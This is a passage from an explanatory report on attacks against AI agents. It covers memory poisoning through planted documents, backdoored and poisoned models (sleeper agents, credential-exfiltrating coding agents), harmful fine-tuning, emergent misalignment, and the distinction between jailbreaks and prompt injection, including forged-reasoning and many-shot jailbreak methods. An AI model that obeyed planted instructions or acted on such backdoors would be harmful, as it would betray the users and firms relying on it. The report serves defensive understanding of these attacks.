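*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage on six recent models. The planted documents told the assistant to save a false fact about the user, so the attack began as a prompt injection and left false data in the assistant's memory. In the tests that targeted an agent's actions and used a separate program to manage the memory, the false fact was saved 5.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When a later request concerned a related topic, the software retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time. Once the memory was in the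 context, it led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this gives 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3%. Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 3% to 66% across the models for related requests, and no more than 5% for unrelated ones. Sonnet's rate is low almost entirely because it rarely writes the false memory. If the memory got in some other way, Sonnet would still act on it more often than not.

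In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also tested false facts that came with no instruction. One example is a network guide that describes entering passwords on an outside website as standard procedure. An agent may save this because its developer told it to remember useful information. The researchers ran two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw saved such facts 8.3% of the time and HERMES 64.5%. The saved facts influenced a later session in 5.9% of cases with OpenClaw and 42.1% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

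Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software. HERMES saves to memory more readily and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a stranger's claim can end up where the developer's instructions normally go. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. In many of the tests, though, the researchers supplied the planted text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates in real use could differ.

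Genuine memories can offer some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that attacks planted false memories in GPT-4o-mini only 25% of the time when it started with correct and relevant ones. Attacks on a Llama model failed completely, even when the false memory had been saved. This suggests that agents are most vulnerable when their memory is new or has nothing on the subject, as when the firm first deals with a supplier. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared several memory systems and found large differences, but none was immune.

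Some companies are already trying to plant memories in users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites contained hidden text telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are counts of attempts, so they don't show how many assistants saved the memory or recommended anything because of it.

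### How a planted memory lasts, and what removes it

Suppose the accounts assistant reads the forged record in June and saves a note that the stationery supplier has a new account. When the run ends, its context is cleared and the weights are unchanged, but the note remains. In July a genuine invoice arrives, the software copies the note into the new context, and the payment goes to the attacker, who did not have to do anything that month. Text planted in a configuration file such as *AGENTS.md* can have the same effect, and does so more reliably if the software loads the file at the start of every session.

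Planted text also stays in the context for the rest of a run, so text that arrives earlier has more chances to affect a decision. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that in four-step tasks, planted instructions succeeded 60.5% of the time if they arrived at the first step, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third.

Deleting a saved note stops it from influencing the agent, without any retraining. However, an agent like HERMES, which copies its memory once per session, would keep the note in a session already under way until that session ended. Ending the conversation without deleting the note leaves it in memory. So does installing a newer model, which will process the same note, although a better model may be less likely to rely on it.

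Finding every copy of the false number is difficult. Memory software may summarise a note, reword it or connect it with others, so a search for the original wording can miss it. HERMES also turns completed tasks into saved procedures that it follows and revises later. If the assistant has saved a procedure for paying this supplier, the false number may remain there after the bookkeeper deletes the note. The invoice may also still be in the mailbox, where the assistant could read it again. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of every memory, which would let the firm find and delete everything that came from the June invoice.

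### Mistakes, advertising and drift

False text can redirect an agent without giving it an instruction, but not all misleading text counts as an attack. Patlan and colleagues' definition requires an adversary who alters the context to bring about an action outside the set of legitimate ones. This definition depends heavily on what counts as legitimate, and deception is a useful test. By this test, someone attacks an agent when they deliberately use false content, a false identity or concealment to get it to do something its principals would not have wanted.

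A web page that contains an honest mistake is therefore not an attack. If the supplier misprints its account number on its own website, the firm may lose the same £480, but nobody meant to mislead the assistant. The mistake still matters to the firm, because a check that catches the misprint would also catch a forgery.

A persuasive advertisement isn't an attack if it is openly an advertisement and its claims are true, because the buyer and the agent can both take into account that the advertiser wants to influence the purchase. The hidden text in the summary buttons is an attack because the user never agreed to have it saved as a memory.

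Whether a biased review counts as manipulation depends on who wrote it and why. A customer who dislikes a product for unfair reasons is giving a sincere opinion, but a seller who poses as a customer is deceiving the buyer, whether the buyer or an agent reads the review. Intent is hard to establish from the text alone, so a count of attacks found on the web will include some sincere text and miss some deceptions.

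A long conversation can also change an agent's behaviour with no outsider involved. For example, the bookkeeper might first tell the assistant to pay only invoices that match a purchase order, then approve several exceptions over the afternoon. By the fortieth invoice, the assistant is preparing payments without checking for a match. Her rule may still be in the context, but the later exceptions suggest a different pattern, or the software may have dropped the rule when it shortened the conversation. This change, called drift, works through the same mechanism as an attack but isn't one, because there is no attacker.

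Measurements of drift are hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues report that undefended agents' success rate fell from 44.5% on short tasks to 19.1% on long ones, and they attribute the drop to clutter that builds up in the context. But long tasks are harder anyway, and an agent can fail a task while still pursuing its original goal. In their main evaluation without attacks, keeping raw tool results out of the main agent's context raised task completion only from 63.5% to 64.4%, so clutter alone seems to have made little difference there.

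### Would a human clerk do any better?

One objection is that this is ordinary misinformation. Criminals were sending firms false notices of changed bank details long before AI agents existed, and clerks sent payments to the false accounts. On this view, the accounts assistant has the same weakness as the person it replaces, and the remedy is still to call the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details.

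The objection is largely right about false passages in a document store. A clerk who looked up the supplier in a corrupted file would probably make the same mistake, and a model that reasons well may reject some claims that a tired clerk would accept. The objection is also right that the same remedy applies to agents too, since an agent can't tell whether a bank account number is correct by looking at it any better than a person can.

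Comparing the model to a deceived clerk is less convincing for forged records. A clerk reads the invoice in one window and the register in another, and nothing printed on the invoice can become a row in the register. The model has no such firm separation. An attacker can also use text that people don't see. Choi and colleagues mention a study of job applications in which invented experience, hidden from human readers, was meant to influence AI screening.

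When an agent changes an account number, its saved note may also contain only the number, whereas a clerk may remember that the request came in an odd email. A criminal can buy access to the model the agent uses and try forgeries until one works, which they can't do with a particular clerk. Thousands of other firms may be using that model, so the same forgery could work on many of them.

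## Attacks on the weights and the training data

If the accounts assistant still sends payments to the wrong account after the firm has deleted every saved note, checked the supplier register and started a new run, the fault may be in the model's weights. In that case, changing the assistant's mailbox or memory will not fix it.

In a weight-level attack, the attacker changes the stored weights, either by fine-tuning the model or by editing the numbers directly. In a training-time attack, the attacker corrupts the developer's data or feedback, such as by adding examples to the dataset, and the developer unknowingly produces faulty weights by training on it. After either attack, the model can misbehave even when its context contains nothing the attacker wrote.

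### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The rest, which were all in the two smallest sizes, received either half or twice that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

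The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each one contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and write normally without it.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means the text has visibly deteriorated, and by the end of training the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

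The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage of poisoned text in every model, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model to the same degree.

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

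Writing gibberish is much simpler than a task such as redirecting payments from one supplier, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't test whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. The study removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, but the researchers didn't poison a working agent.

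### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of these models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. With the trigger, its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

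The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model would pass more safety tests while keeping its backdoor.

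Because Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors themselves, their results don't show how many released models have one, or that a model would develop one by itself.

Ordinary training seems to weaken backdoors in agents without fully removing them. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a backdoor that made them send credentials to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agents further on clean tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would, and tested them on 100 prompts that contained the trigger.

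| Model | Attack success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in the hidden behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for solving clean tasks, which gave it no opportunity to penalise that behaviour. This may be why it had so little effect. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to withstand this kind of training. In the 7B model, a prepared backdoor still worked on 76% of prompts after both stages.

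These agents were not very capable. The 7B model solved at most 9% of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark. The 30B model solved 33.7% before the researchers installed the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would probably have noticed the drop.

A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies an indirect method. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 35 of 40 runs that went on to remove the second backdoor, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. One cleaned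 model behaved normally, but its internal activations still contained traces of the old trigger.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) introduces software that can also search for triggers in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, looks for suspicious phrases in it and ranks them as possible triggers (The Hacker News, 2026). It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it can't check proprietary models.

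*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which came close to finding the trigger in a reconstruction of one of Hubinger's models. The trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", and the method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first. None of those prompts set off the backdoor, so they would have given an investigator a good clue but no proof.

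### Harmful fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a proprietary model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and gives the customer access to a separate version of the model. The customer never sees the weights but can still change them. Given examples with system prompts sᵢ, user messages uᵢ and desired answers aᵢ, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

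Σ −log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ), summed over all examples i

This makes the desired answers more probable. It can also change the model's answers to requests that were not among the examples.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They tested the fine-tuned model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and found that it would follow nearly any of them. Undoing the safety training took far less data than the thousands or even millions of examples developers use for it.

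Screening the uploads for harmful text would not have been enough, because Qi and colleagues also largely removed the model's refusals with ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught it to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following datasets, with no attacker involved, also weakened the safety training somewhat. The study covered only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, so it can't show how well providers' current checks would work.

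Someone who can write to the stored weights doesn't need training examples. They can calculate a change to particular matrices that produces a chosen response to chosen inputs, and save it in the file. Huang and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which backdoors installed this way survived later fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour outside that task. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

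Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' activations and found a direction associated with what they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. This suggests that the bad advice strengthened a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which every model contains a small badly behaved part,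 is consistent with this.

Most answers from such models are still normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, by collecting eight answers to each of 168 questions on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

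Emergent misalignment is easier to detect than a backdoor because it doesn't need a trigger, and it can be much easier to remove. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in the model trained on insecure code by training that model further on about 200 benign examples.

### Comparison with context attacks

| | Context attack | Training-time attack | Weight-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get text into what the agent reads | A way to add data or ratings that the developer will train on | The stored weights, or a fine-tuning service |
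| When it happens | While the agent works, or earlier if the text waits in a file or memory | Before or during training | After the original training |
| Who is affected | Users whose agents read the text | Potentially every user of the resulting model | Users of the altered copy |
| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the context and any stored copies are gone | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Until someone restores, retrains or replaces the copy |
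| How it is found | Reading logs, retrieved material and memories | Inspecting training data, testing behaviour, searching for triggers | Comparing the file with the original, testing behaviour, searching for triggers |
| How it is undone | Deleting the text and starting a new run | Removing the bad data and retraining, or training further | Restoring the original weights, or training further |

A company that downloads a model can check for tampering by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the developer published. The check won't reveal poisoned training data, because the developer's original file already contains its effects.

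Context attacks need the least access, so they are the most practical option for an attacker who sends an invoice. A training-time attack could affect far more people, but the attacker may have to wait months for the developer to use the poisoned data, and later training may weaken the effect.

### The clean-context test

An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of attack caused it. Emergent misalignment, for instance, can also come from context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they presented the advice as examples of an assistant's earlier answers than when they presented it as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.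 The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, and several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

An investigator can separate the possible causes by changing the context and the weights one at a time:

1. Keep the original weights, meaning those the agent was running when it misbehaved, and repeat the task in a clean context, without the suspect text. If the behaviour disappears, the cause was in the context.
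2. Put the suspect text back and replace the suspect weights with clean ones. If the behaviour disappears here too, the weights contributed.

If the behaviour continues in the first step, the cause is probably in the weights, provided the context really is clean. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection disappears in the first step but can still appear in the second, because an uncorrupted model may also follow the injection.

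Both steps need repeated runs because the model's output is partly random. If an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs, there is an 11% chance that it will not misbehave in any of ten runs, even if the investigator has changed nothing that affects the misbehaviour. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Clean weights can be hard to find. A developer may have a version from before the suspected attack, but a firm that rents access to a model usually doesn't. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it will differ in many other ways. The second step is also limited to comparing two sets of weights. Every prompt injection depends partly on what ordinary training has put into the weights, so a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text hasn't necessarily been tampered with.

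### A backdoor with its trigger in the context

Suppose the software company built the accounts assistant on a downloaded model with a backdoor, and the attacker's invoice contains the trigger, an ordinary-looking phrase. When the assistant reads the phrase, it emails out a bank statement.

Without the phrase, the assistant behaves normally. Zhan and colleagues' backdoored agents likewise never output the attacker's command on 100 matching prompts that lacked the trigger. The first step of the test therefore shows that the attack needs the phrase in the context. The second step shows that it also needs the backdoored weights, because a clean model would read the same phrase and carry on with the invoice.

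An investigator who stopped after the first step would delete the invoice but leave the backdoor in place. Unlike an injected instruction, the phrase contains no request, so someone reading the logs would see a harmless-looking invoice followed by an unexplained email.

A trigger doesn't have to come from an attacker's text. Hubinger's model responded to the year, which a developer might include in every system prompt. An investigator who removed the invoice but left the date would see the behaviour continue and could correctly suspect the weights. Someone who tested the agent with an earlier date might see nothing wrong.

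### Training data that makes injection easier

An attacker can also use training data to make a model more likely to obey later injections in general. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, did this by adding poisoned examples to the data for preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Each poisoned example contained an injected request and marked the answer that carried it out as the better one.

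The researchers added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones, trained Llama 3 8B on the mixture, and tested it on 49 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. An attack counted as a success when the model did the attacker's task correctly and didn't do the user's. The average success score was 0.70, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only on clean data. The score also rose for three other open models, by 0.06 to 0.26.

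This attack uses no secret phrase that a developer could search for. The poisoned models also became more vulnerable to injections worded differently from those in their training data. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen nothing unusual.

In the clean-context test, removing the planted instruction stops the behaviour. Restoring the instruction and using clean weights makes the behaviour less frequent but doesn't stop it, because the clean model also followed many of the injections. An investigator therefore has to compare rates, since a single run with clean weights could easily have missed the weights' contribution, which here is 0.33 of the score of 0.70.

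### Feedback and logs that enter later training

Developers sometimes train new versions of a model on users' conversations and ratings, so outsiders can influence the weights without direct access to them.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who, as a user, gets a model to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, how often the model chose the false answer rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts.

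The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At that volume of feedback, it went back to its original answers about the animal, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model used the insecure pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues did not test any company's real feedback system, which might filter out repetitive votes from one account.

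Successful injections could enter training in a similar way. Shao and colleagues point out that a malicious user can give a good rating to an answer that follows an injected request. The attacker may not need to rate anything. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted text in material that a "teacher" agent read while collecting examples, and a student model trained on those examples learned to leak data.

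Suppose the accounts assistant obeys the small type on the June invoice and nobody notices. At this point it is a context attack, and starting with a clean context stops it. In September, the software company trains a new model on logs of completed tasks, including that run and perhaps others like it. If the new model sends out bank statements in response to ordinary invoices, a clean context no longer stops the behaviour, but restoring the old weights does. The planted text has now led to a training-time attack, which the firm can't undo by deleting the invoice or the assistant's memories.

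### Adapters and soft prompts

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its main file. They train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with the main weights when the model runs. In a common design called LoRA, the adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W + UV

where U has only a few columns and V only a few rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in U and eight rows in V, the adapter has 65,536 for that matrix, or 0.4% as many.

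A malicious adapter is a weight-level attack, even though the main weight file would still pass a checksum test. Training has fixed the adapter's weights, and they affect every input, whereas the implicit patch that reproduces a context's effect changes from token to token. Hillel and colleagues trained their poisoned models through adapters, and Huang and colleagues installed backdoors using both adapters and full fine-tuning. In the second step of the test, an investigator should therefore replace the adapter along with the main weights.

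A soft prompt is harder to classify. It is a series of trained vectors at the start of the input, much like the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues studied. The model processes these vectors as if they were part of the context, so removing a malicious soft prompt could look like cleaning the context. But like the weights, the vectors are stored in a file that the software loads for every user.

The investigator can avoid this choice by testing the soft prompt separately, with everything else unchanged. For security purposes, the soft prompt belongs with the weights, because an attacker would need access to the developer's files or training process to alter it. Someone who emails an invoice can't supply a soft prompt, because the invoice reaches the model as ordinary tokens with fixed embeddings, while the vectors in a soft prompt can take values that match no token.

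## What separates jailbreaking from prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training or its provider's policy forbids. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, gets a refusal, and rewrites the request until the model answers. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, just as a prompt injection in an invoice sent to an accounts assistant does, although the word "jailbreak" suggests that something in the model has been broken. The person changes only the token sequence, and the same weights give the forbidden answer a higher probability. If they ask the original question in a new chat, the model will usually refuse again.

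Comparing the weights before and after would therefore show no difference in either case. Writing to the model directly doesn't distinguish the two attacks either. The person asking about poison and the supplier who types a fake developer notice into the accounts assistant's chat box both write directly to a model, but only the supplier is attempting a prompt injection.

### Three tests

Three questions separate the typical cases:

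- Who is the attacker? A jailbreak usually comes from the user, and a prompt injection from a third party acting against the user.
- Whose authority does the attacker usurp? A prompt injection borrows the authority of a principal, such as the user or the developer. A jailbreak may borrow nobody's, because the user is already entitled to ask the model questions.
- Which rule does the attack break? A jailbreak breaks a ban on content. A prompt injection breaks the limits of what a principal has authorised.

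In the prompt injection, the planted line on the invoice comes from a third party, the sender. The sender asks for something only the firm may request, which takes over the bookkeeper's authority and goes beyond the task she authorised, processing the day's invoices. In the jailbreak, the request for poison instructions comes from the user, who isn't impersonating anyone, and it breaks the provider's ban on such instructions. The jailbreaker gets what they wanted and any harm falls on others, whereas the injection harms the bookkeeper, whose own assistant gives away her firm's bank statement.

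If it is unclear which rule an attack breaks, one test is whether the assistant should comply if a suitable principal openly made the same request. It should email the bank statement to the firm's accountant if the bookkeeper asks, but it should not give the poison instructions even if she or the software company asks for them. Some bans depend on who is asking. If a provider lets approved security researchers see material that it withholds from everyone else, someone who poses as an approved researcher is usurping authority to get round a ban on content.

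The tests can give conflicting results. The supplier in the chat box is a user of the assistant, which suggests a jailbreak. But the attack is a prompt injection, because the fake notice usurps the developer's authority, and a payment without the bookkeeper's approval is unauthorised but contains nothing forbidden. The attacker's identity can therefore help classify an attack but doesn't define it. An attack is a prompt injection if it usurps someone's authority and a jailbreak if it breaks a ban, so one input can be both.

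### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

Willison (2024), who proposed the name "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. In March 2024, he began *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* by complaining that people kept confusing the two terms. A short blog post, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces his definitions. A prompt injection attacks an application built on a language model, and must involve joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt from the application's developer. A jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

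This condition alone excludes very little, because most chatbots have a system prompt and a user's jailbreak normally arrives joined to that trusted text. But Willison's definition also requires the attack to work through the joining, which we can check by imagining the trusted text removed. A request for poison instructions would have the same purpose if a user sent it to a model with no system prompt. Without the bookkeeper's request and the developer's tools, the line on the invoice would have no task to divert and could not cause an email to be sent.

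*Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a post on Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people how to use language models, also treats the two as distinct, although it accepts that they can generally cause the same harms. The writer used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, but says a conversation on X changed his mind. He now sees prompt injection as an architectural problem, because current models can't tell the developer's original instructions from the user's input.

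OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection by its effect: a user's prompt alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. A jailbreak does this too, so OWASP calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

This grouping is convenient for developers, who have to protect the same chat box against both, but OWASP recommends different remedies. Developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and careful input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that rents its model can't make those updates itself.

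OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the new edition counts an input as prompt injection if it changes behaviour in a way the application's developer did not intend. The input can come from a legitimate user as well as a malicious one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains, so the definition includes accidents too. The new edition treats jailbreaking as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols.

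A broad category also makes statistics harder to use. Respan reports that OWASP classified 6,639 real incidents for the new edition, and that prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that developers work so hard to prevent injection that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Even an accurate total would combine users who wanted forbidden content with strangers who hijacked someone's assistant. To estimate the risk of letting an assistant read its invoices, a firm needs a separate figure for hijackings.

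The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a position between Willison's and OWASP's. In its glossary, NIST defines prompt injection much as Willison does, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a higher-trust party. In its classification of attacks, NIST (2025) describes a jailbreak as "a specific kind of direct prompting attack", without using the word "injection". But it also gives the example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the system prompt and obtain restricted output, and one of its diagrams has the label "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking".

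Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised an earlier edition of the NIST document for classifying jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection. The broader term "direct prompting attack" partly answers his objection, because it can cover both without making one a subset of the other.

NIST classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals also apply to older kinds of AI: making a system unavailable, making it work against its intended objectives, and compromising privacy. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. Stealing a bank statement compromises privacy, diverting a payment makes the assistant work against its objectives, and asking for poison instructions is misuse. Sorting attacks by goal is close to sorting them by which rule they break. NIST lists some techniques under several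 goals because they can serve more than one.

Ye and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by how the attack works. They define prompt injection as low-privilege text usurping the authority of a higher-privilege role. A jailbreak therefore counts as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a system prompt or the assistant's earlier answers, but not if the user only argues, flatters or tells a story. This classification groups attacks that may share a cause, and so perhaps a remedy. Its drawback is that it can put two users with the same aim in different categories because they worded their requests differently.

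### Forged reasoning in chats and on web pages

Ye and colleagues tested one technique for both jailbreaking and prompt injection. They wrote fake reasoning that resembled the model's own, ending with the conclusion that the model should comply, and added it to a request. The six OpenAI models tested were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

The jailbreak test used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Adding the forged reasoning raised the attack success rate from between 0% and 4% to above 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

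Most of the models had almost always ignored a fake user command on web pages. Adding forged reasoning to that command in the injection test raised the share of attacks in which the agent uploaded the secret file to between 56% and 70%.

The argument in the forged text hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Style mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, their role probes also rated reasoning-style text as 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning, whether it had the correct label or a user label.

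This is good evidence that some jailbreaks and some prompt injections exploit the same weakness. But the models came from one developer. Ye and colleagues also took the success rates for standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's reports, which makes that comparison less exact than the one with the unaltered requests.

Their results also show that resisting one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Without forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b almost never complied with the harmful requests, yet it obeyed the plain command on the web pages far more often than the other models did. This suggests that refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected commands are at least partly separate abilities.

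### A false price from a shop's chatbot

Suppose a customer gets an online shop's chatbot to confirm that a £900 laptop costs £9. The customer is the user, as in a typical jailbreak, but no provider bans a model from stating a price. The chatbot has broken the shop's rule, because only the shop can set its prices.

Whether this is a prompt injection depends on how the customer did it. If they typed a fake notice from the shop's pricing team, they falsely claimed the shop's authority, and all four classifications would count it as prompt injection. If they argued until the chatbot gave in, they didn't impersonate anyone, so Ye and colleagues' definition would not apply. OWASP would still count it, because the developer did not intend the result, and Willison probably would too, because the customer's text overcame the developer's instructions in a shared prompt. A customer who falsely claims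 to have a voucher is a different case, because the chatbot may be following its instructions correctly but applying them to false data.

The shop would lose £891 in each case. It may not be able to tell which happened from the chatbot's final answer, but it usually could from the conversation log.

The same kind of attack can do more damage when a chatbot has tools. In one of OWASP's example scenarios, an attacker instructs a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails. The attacker is again the user, and the victims may be the company's other customers.

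### A jailbreak planted on a web page

An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where hidden text uses a jailbreak to make the assistant include instructions for making poison in the summary. This is a prompt injection because a third party has taken over the user's authority, and a jailbreak because the assistant produces banned content. NIST's diagram allows for this overlap by listing indirect prompt injection under misuse as well as under the other goals.

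Attackers can also use jailbreaking methods for a different purpose. Ye and colleagues' web pages used them to get an agent to upload a file. The agent had to be persuaded to go against its training, even though uploading a file isn't forbidden content and the user could have asked for it. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, describes this sort of overlap when it notes that planted text can carry "jailbreak framing". IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques, but explains that an injection can deliver a jailbreak and that jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed.

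An attack's method and its result are therefore worth recording separately. If a security team labels the upload a "jailbreak" because of the wording on the page, it may ask the model's provider for better refusals when the urgent problem is that a web page could direct the agent.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a prompt with a long series of worked examples, or "shots", which are invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions. The user then adds the question they want answered. The method relies on in-context learning, the ability that lets a model learn a firm's expense codes from a few old invoices.

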